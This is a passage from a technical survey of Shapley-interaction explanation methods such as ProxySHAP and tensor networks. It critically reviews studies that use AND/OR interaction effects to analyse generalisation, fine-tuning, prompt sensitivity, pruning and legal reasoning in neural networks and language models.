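Adding up the last column gives the model's AND effects, which are 3 for b, 3 for c, 2 for the pair a and b, and −3 for the pair b and c.

ProxySHAP computes the score of a set S in one pass through the leaves. The share of a leaf's prediction that goes to S depends only on the sizes of L, R, S and the overlap of S with L, so one formula gives it directly. Multiplying out the brackets would take 2^|L| terms per leaf. The running time is polynomial even for deep trees, while a tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients. In most tests, this method was between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through the Fourier coefficients.

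### Correcting what the trees miss

The scores from the leaves are exact for the trees, but not for the model. Since the indices are linear, the difference between the model v and the fitted trees v̂ supplies what is missing:

index(v) = index(v̂) + index(v − v̂).

ProxySHAP can estimate the last term by direct sampling, using the same masks as before. Direct sampling is noisier for functions with larger values, so applying it to the trees' small errors gives much less noise than applying it to the model's outputs. If every mask is included, the corrected scores are exact.

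For larger sets, however, the noise can still exceed the error that it is supposed to correct. Thies and colleagues prove that if every mask size is equally likely, the variance for a Shapley interaction of order k ≥ 2 is at most proportional to

B² · n^(k−1)/m,

where B is the largest absolute value of the sampled function and m is the number of masks. For single features, log n replaces n^(k−1). With 100 features and 10,000 masks, the ratio n^(k−1)/m is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. Ignoring the constant factor, the standard deviation can thus be a tenth of B for a pair but as large as B for a triple.

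The variance grows this quickly because the Shapley index depends heavily on a few rare masks. With 100 features, each draw has about a one in 500,000 chance of producing the mask that shows only a given pair. When that mask appears, the estimator multiplies the model's output by about 5,000. For larger sets, such masks are even rarer and their multipliers are larger.

The theorem assumes that the sampled function doesn't depend on the masks, but here the trees and the correction use the same masks. Thies and colleagues tried separate masks for the two steps and got worse results.

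They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction could improve pair scores with up to 90 features if the budget was large. For triples, it made the scores worse with more than 30 features, even at large budgets.

### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with earlier methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. ProxySHAP had the lowest error for most datasets and budgets, often by a factor of ten or more. KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes better for pairwise interactions when there were about 30 features and many masks. A version of ProxySHAP that replaces trees with linear regression on interactions also had the lowest error in some cases, mostly for pairwise interactions.

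The comparison somewhat favours trees. In 24 of the 54 datasets, including every dataset with more than 90 features, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and synthetic functions. But exact scores for the image and text classifiers were available only for inputs with at most 25 features. The results therefore provide little evidence of how accurate the scores would be for a language model reading hundreds of words.

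The comparison with ProxySPEX is also limited because Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees with default settings, whereas ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees. They did this to isolate the effect of the later steps. For inputs with more than 1,000 features, they found that ProxySHAP did much better with 2,000 trees of depth three than with the default 100 trees of depth six, but ProxySPEX did not improve with those settings.

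Another experiment used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, with 60 to 72 image patches and words as features. No exact scores were available for comparison, so the methods were compared by how much the match score changed as the features each ranked highest were added or removed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and the original regression method. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

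### Tensor networks

A *tensor network* stores a very large table of numbers as a product of small ones. TT-FSI, by Kim and Lee, uses one to represent the formula for Faith-Shap, not the model's outputs, so it makes no assumption about the model but still needs all 2ⁿ outputs. It was up to 280 times faster than a direct implementation and used up to 290 times less memory than existing methods.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) instead uses a tensor network as the fitted model, for inputs such as molecules. For a molecule, the network has one small table per atom and a link for each chemical bond. Information about an interaction between distant atoms has to pass through all the links between them, so the fit favours interactions between neighbours. With about 50 runs, the estimated Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. This accuracy may not hold for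 a model that relies on many long-range interactions, which would need larger tables and more runs.

### What each fitted model tends to miss

| Method | What it favours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | No particular kind of interaction | Effects smaller than the noise |
| Regression up to order k | Sets of at most k features | Larger sets, whose effects distort the smaller ones |
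| Boosted trees | Interactions with visible lower-order parts | Parities, and ANDs or ORs of many features |
| Tensor network shaped like the input | Interactions between neighbours | Dense long-range interactions |

Tree-fitting algorithms miss parities because of how they choose splits. At each step, the algorithm usually picks the split that most reduces squared error. For the first split, the reduction is the square of the feature's own Fourier coefficient. In the three-word model this is 0.25 for a, 1.56 for b and 0.56 for c, so the tree splits on b first.

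In the idealised version of "never fails", where masking either word alone reverses the output and masking both restores it, the only non-zero coefficient belongs to the pair. Splitting on "never" first gives two branches with the same average, so it doesn't reduce the error, even though the tree could easily find the pair after that split. In a long review, splits on other words would reduce the error more by chance, so the tree would use those instead. Real double negatives are probably easier to find, because the effects of the two words rarely balance so exactly.

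Butler and colleagues tested the extreme case with a synthetic function made of ten parities, each over five randomly chosen features, and no lower-order terms. Boosted trees did poorly on it. On a function that also included all the subsets of such five-feature sets, boosted trees did far better than a LASSO, a random forest or a small neural network.

An AND of ten words is hard for a different reason. It is perfectly hierarchical, but its Fourier coefficients are so small that a tree's first split would reduce the squared error by only about a millionth of the squared effect. Random masks also rarely keep all ten words, so the data contain too few examples of the effect for more trees or better tuning to recover it.

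SPEX can find a two-word parity even when neither word has an effect on its own, so it may be worth the extra runs when such reversals matter. Adding suspected pairs to ProxySPEX's final regression is an option that needs fewer runs. All the pairs among 30 candidate words add only 435 terms, and testing them requires no new runs if a few thousand masks are already available.

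## What interactions have shown about trained models

Most studies that use AND and OR effects to draw conclusions about networks choose about ten features and run the network on every mask of them, so they have no sampling error. Their results can still be partly due to the extraction method, because noise grows with interaction order, the split into AND and OR effects isn't always unique, and so few features may leave out much of the input.

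### Generalisation by order

Zhang, Ren and Lou tested which interactions carry over to new data by comparing the two VGG-16 networks mentioned earlier. Each was trained on half of the training images in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The networks shared over 70% of the strength of first-order effects but only 32.75% of the strength of sixth-order effects. They shared 42.7% of the strength of positive effects and 31.6% of the strength of negative ones.

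Noise alone could produce both patterns. An order-six effect has nearly six times the noise of a single-feature effect, but the salience threshold is the same for both. More spurious effects therefore pass the threshold at order six, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in the second network. Noise can also reduce the shared fraction more for negative effects than for positive ones. Suppose the real effects in both networks total +8 and −2, and noise adds spurious effects totaling +4 and −4 to the first network. The second network then shares 8/12 of the first network's positive strength but only 2/6 of its negative strength.

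A useful control would compare two networks trained on the same half from different random starting weights. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* suggests that even these networks might share few interactions. Late in training, complex and mutually cancelling interactions appeared on only some training samples. Two networks with different low-layer parameters usually had completely different sets of such samples, even with the same architecture and data. The change of images may therefore not explain all of the drop from 70% to 33%.

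The same paper measures generalisation within a single network, which avoids this problem. It averages each effect over training samples and again over test samples, then divides the sum of the smaller averages by the sum of the larger ones. An effect that averages 3 in training and 2 in testing would score 2/3 on its own. The score was lower for higher-order effects in all four networks, which included a VGG-13 image classifier and a small BERT model for film reviews. But averages of noisy effects differ between any two groups of samples. Comparing two random halves of the training samples would show how much of the decline comes from noise.

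### Two phases of training

As described earlier, medium- and high-order effects shrink early in training, then return as overfitting sets in and the gap between test and training loss widens. Zhang, Ren and Lou also saw this in a VGG-16 they trained for 256 passes over Tiny-ImageNet and tested on 200 images.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by treating training as a regression. The target y(S) is the fully trained network's output on each masked input, and the coefficients w(T) are the AND effects partway through training. They assume that each effect's trigger, normally 0 or 1, has independent noise with variance 2^|T|·σ². Minimising the expected squared error then means minimising

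average over S of (y(S) − Σ over T⊆S of w(T))² + σ² · Σ over T of 2^|T| · w(T)².

The second term penalises large effects, and the penalty doubles with each order. High-order effects also apply to fewer masked inputs, so they do less to reduce the first term. For an effect of order k considered alone, the solution is the final effect divided by 1 + 4ᵏσ². If σ² is 0.01, a single-feature effect keeps 96% of its final size, an order-three effect 61% and an order-five effect 9%. If σ² is 0.0001, the order-five effect keeps 91%.

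On this account, the network first loses its random initial effects and approaches the solution for a large σ². Then σ² falls, and higher-order effects return. The theory gives a clear reason for this sequence but assumes much of what it explains. It takes the final effects from the trained network and assumes that σ² falls, and the researchers chose σ² at each stage to fit the observed distribution. A stronger test would estimate the noise separately, perhaps from how much the outputs vary between neighbouring stages of training, and use that estimate to predict the distribution.

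*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* reports an experiment that makes the second phase harder to interpret. The researchers added random noise to the weights of well-trained image classifiers and measured how the interactions changed. The changes were concentrated at medium orders, like the interactions that appear during overfitting, and grew as more noise was added. Small adversarial changes to the input images had a similar effect.

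Adding random noise to a model's weights produces a bulge in interaction strength at medium orders, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis that interactions that don't generalise are mostly of medium order. But the bulge isn't specific to overfitting, because adding noise involves no memorisation. Independent errors in the outputs also produce a bulge. With ten features, the total strength of the resulting AND effects at order k is proportional to C(10, k)·√(2ᵏ), which peaks at order six.

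The change during training is probably real, but its cause is unclear. An overfitted network may have learned specific patterns of five or six features, or its outputs may have become more irregular under masking. The distribution over orders can't distinguish these explanations. The paper acknowledges that it can't determine whether any particular interaction generalises.

### Supervised fine-tuning

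*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracks interactions in five open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and the other datasets contain legal questions and general instructions. The features were words sampled from the prompt, and the output was the log odds of the first token of the correct response.

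The researchers sorted salient effects into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. Most removals happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed effects were mostly high-order, and their positive and negative values nearly cancelled. A second language model shared almost none of them, but in most cases it shared more than half of the strength of the preserved effects. Effects that appeared later were also mostly high-order, with positive and negative values that nearly cancelled. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then mainly overfits, so large datasets may add little.

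Each step of the first stage used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples, more than the whole of GoEmotions. The stage is short only compared with the full 30 passes over the data, so the result is poor evidence that a small number of examples is enough.

The comparison with a second model is also uneven, because that model was fine-tuned on the same data. If both models started with the same interaction effect and fine-tuning removed it from both, the effect would count as unshared. It would be fairer to compare the removed effects with those in the second model before its fine-tuning.

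Some apparent removals may also come from the search rather than from fine-tuning. As described earlier, two searches on one unchanged BERT model shared at most about a fifth of their strongest effects. Those searches used random starting values, which make the problem worse. Repeating the extraction at the same stage of fine-tuning would show how many effects seem to disappear even when the model hasn't changed.

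The paper also tests how well each group of effects alone predicts the correct token. The preserved effects gave a lower loss than the removed ones. This isn't independent support, because the loss depends only on the sum of the group's effects, and the removed effects were already known to sum to nearly zero.

### Changes in the prompt's format

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. Each question appeared in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The researchers masked words in the question and answer options but left the template visible.

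Each salient interaction's score was the difference between its effects under two templates, divided by the average of their absolute sizes. The score is 0 if the effects are equal, 2/3 if one is twice the other, and 2 if they have opposite signs. Average scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A score of 1.268 corresponds to one effect being more than four times the other.

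When changing the template changed a model's answer, about half of the salient effects reversed sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Most effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as hidden instability.

These figures need a baseline, because two unrelated lists would also disagree in sign about half the time. Unrelated lists with normally distributed effects would score about 1.44. Lists with sparse effects would score closer to 2, because a large effect in one list would usually be paired with a small one in the other. Extracting interactions twice from the same prompt, with different starting values, would show how much of the score comes from the search.

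The comparisons between models are more convincing, since all 50 went through the same procedure. Scores were generally lower for larger models, for instruction-tuned models, and for prompts with worked examples. They were higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of active parameters. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers across templates, a check that involves no masking. Changing the salience threshold barely affected the ranking.

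Stability improved most for low-order interactions, although high-order ones were the least stable. The researchers call this unexpected, but noise would explain it. If high-order effects are mostly noise, their instability scores are high in every model and have little room to fall. Low-order effects become more stable as the real signal grows relative to the noise.

### Pruning

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* removes more and more parameters from two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, trained on the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset. An effect counts as preserved if it is still salient after pruning and keeps the same sign.

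| | Light pruning | Heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | 39.7% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy | about 92% | about 10% |
| Strength preserved, orders one to three | 82% | 10% |
| Strength preserved, order four and above | 30% | 1% |

The light-pruning column is more informative. Most of the high-order strength disappeared without affecting accuracy, so the networks didn't need those effects to choose the right category. This fits the view that high-order effects are mostly noise, though it doesn't show whether the noise comes from the network or the extraction.

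The heavier-pruning column is less informative. With ten categories, 10% accuracy is chance level, and the output of a network at chance level may hardly depend on the image. Interactions of every order would then disappear, so the failure can't be attributed specifically to the loss of low-order effects.

The researchers also pruned individual modules in twelve networks, including four language models. Generalisable interactions lost about 10% of their strength when removing a module barely raised the test loss, and about 35% when it raised the loss substantially. This comparison is a useful control because it uses the same extraction for both kinds of module. The result is still a correlation, since removing an important module changes both the loss and the interactions.

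### Legal judgements

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* examines whether language models reach correct legal judgements for acceptable reasons. It covers two general models and two trained for law. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled the phrases in each case as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases include those that describe another person's actions.

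In one example, a model correctly predicts "Assault" for a man called Andy. The relevant phrases say that he chased someone with an axe, bit them and slightly injured them. "Morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant. The forbidden phrases are about Bob, who hit someone with a shovel and caused a death. An AND effect counts as reliable only if its set contains a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR effect, the reliable share is the fraction of its phrases that are relevant.

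The researchers report that more than half of the interactions represent unreasonable or incorrect grounds, even when the output is correct, but the scoring makes this result likely. The example has ten phrases (four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden), so only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND sets can count as reliable. If noise were spread evenly over all sets, about 6% of its AND strength and 40% of its OR strength would count as reliable. Assigning the labels to phrases at random would give a baseline for each case.

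The scoring can also penalise a model for correctly ignoring a phrase. Suppose "hit" raises the score for "Assault" by 1 when it appears alone, but adds nothing when "chased" is also visible. The AND effects are then +1 for "hit" and −1 for the pair "hit" and "chased". Both count as unreliable, although deleting "hit" from the full case does not change the score.

Deleting or replacing the forbidden phrases in the full text is a more direct test. If removing the mention of Bob's shovel lowers the score for "Assault", the model is relying on the wrong person's actions. This test needs only a few runs and doesn't depend on how the output is split into AND and OR effects.

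### Predictions tested by other means

Among these studies, a preliminary experiment in the pruning paper comes closest to confirming a prediction. The researchers trained two networks together and penalised interactions that didn't transfer between them. The networks then kept their performance at higher levels of pruning, which one can check without computing any interactions. But training two networks only to agree in their outputs might help just as much, so one would need to test that before attributing the improvement to the interaction penalty.

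The fine-tuning paper suggests using interactions to decide when to stop training. Its evidence is that the later, cancelling effects appear as the gap between training and test loss grows. But developers can already monitor that gap with much less computation than it takes to run the model on hundreds of masked versions of each prompt. Interactions would be more useful if they gave an earlier warning or helped developers pick a stopping point that led to better results on new data.

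Two experiments described earlier, replacing four words in the trolley prompt and pruning attention heads with ProxySPEX, provide stronger confirmation. In both, a change chosen using the interactions affected the model as expected.
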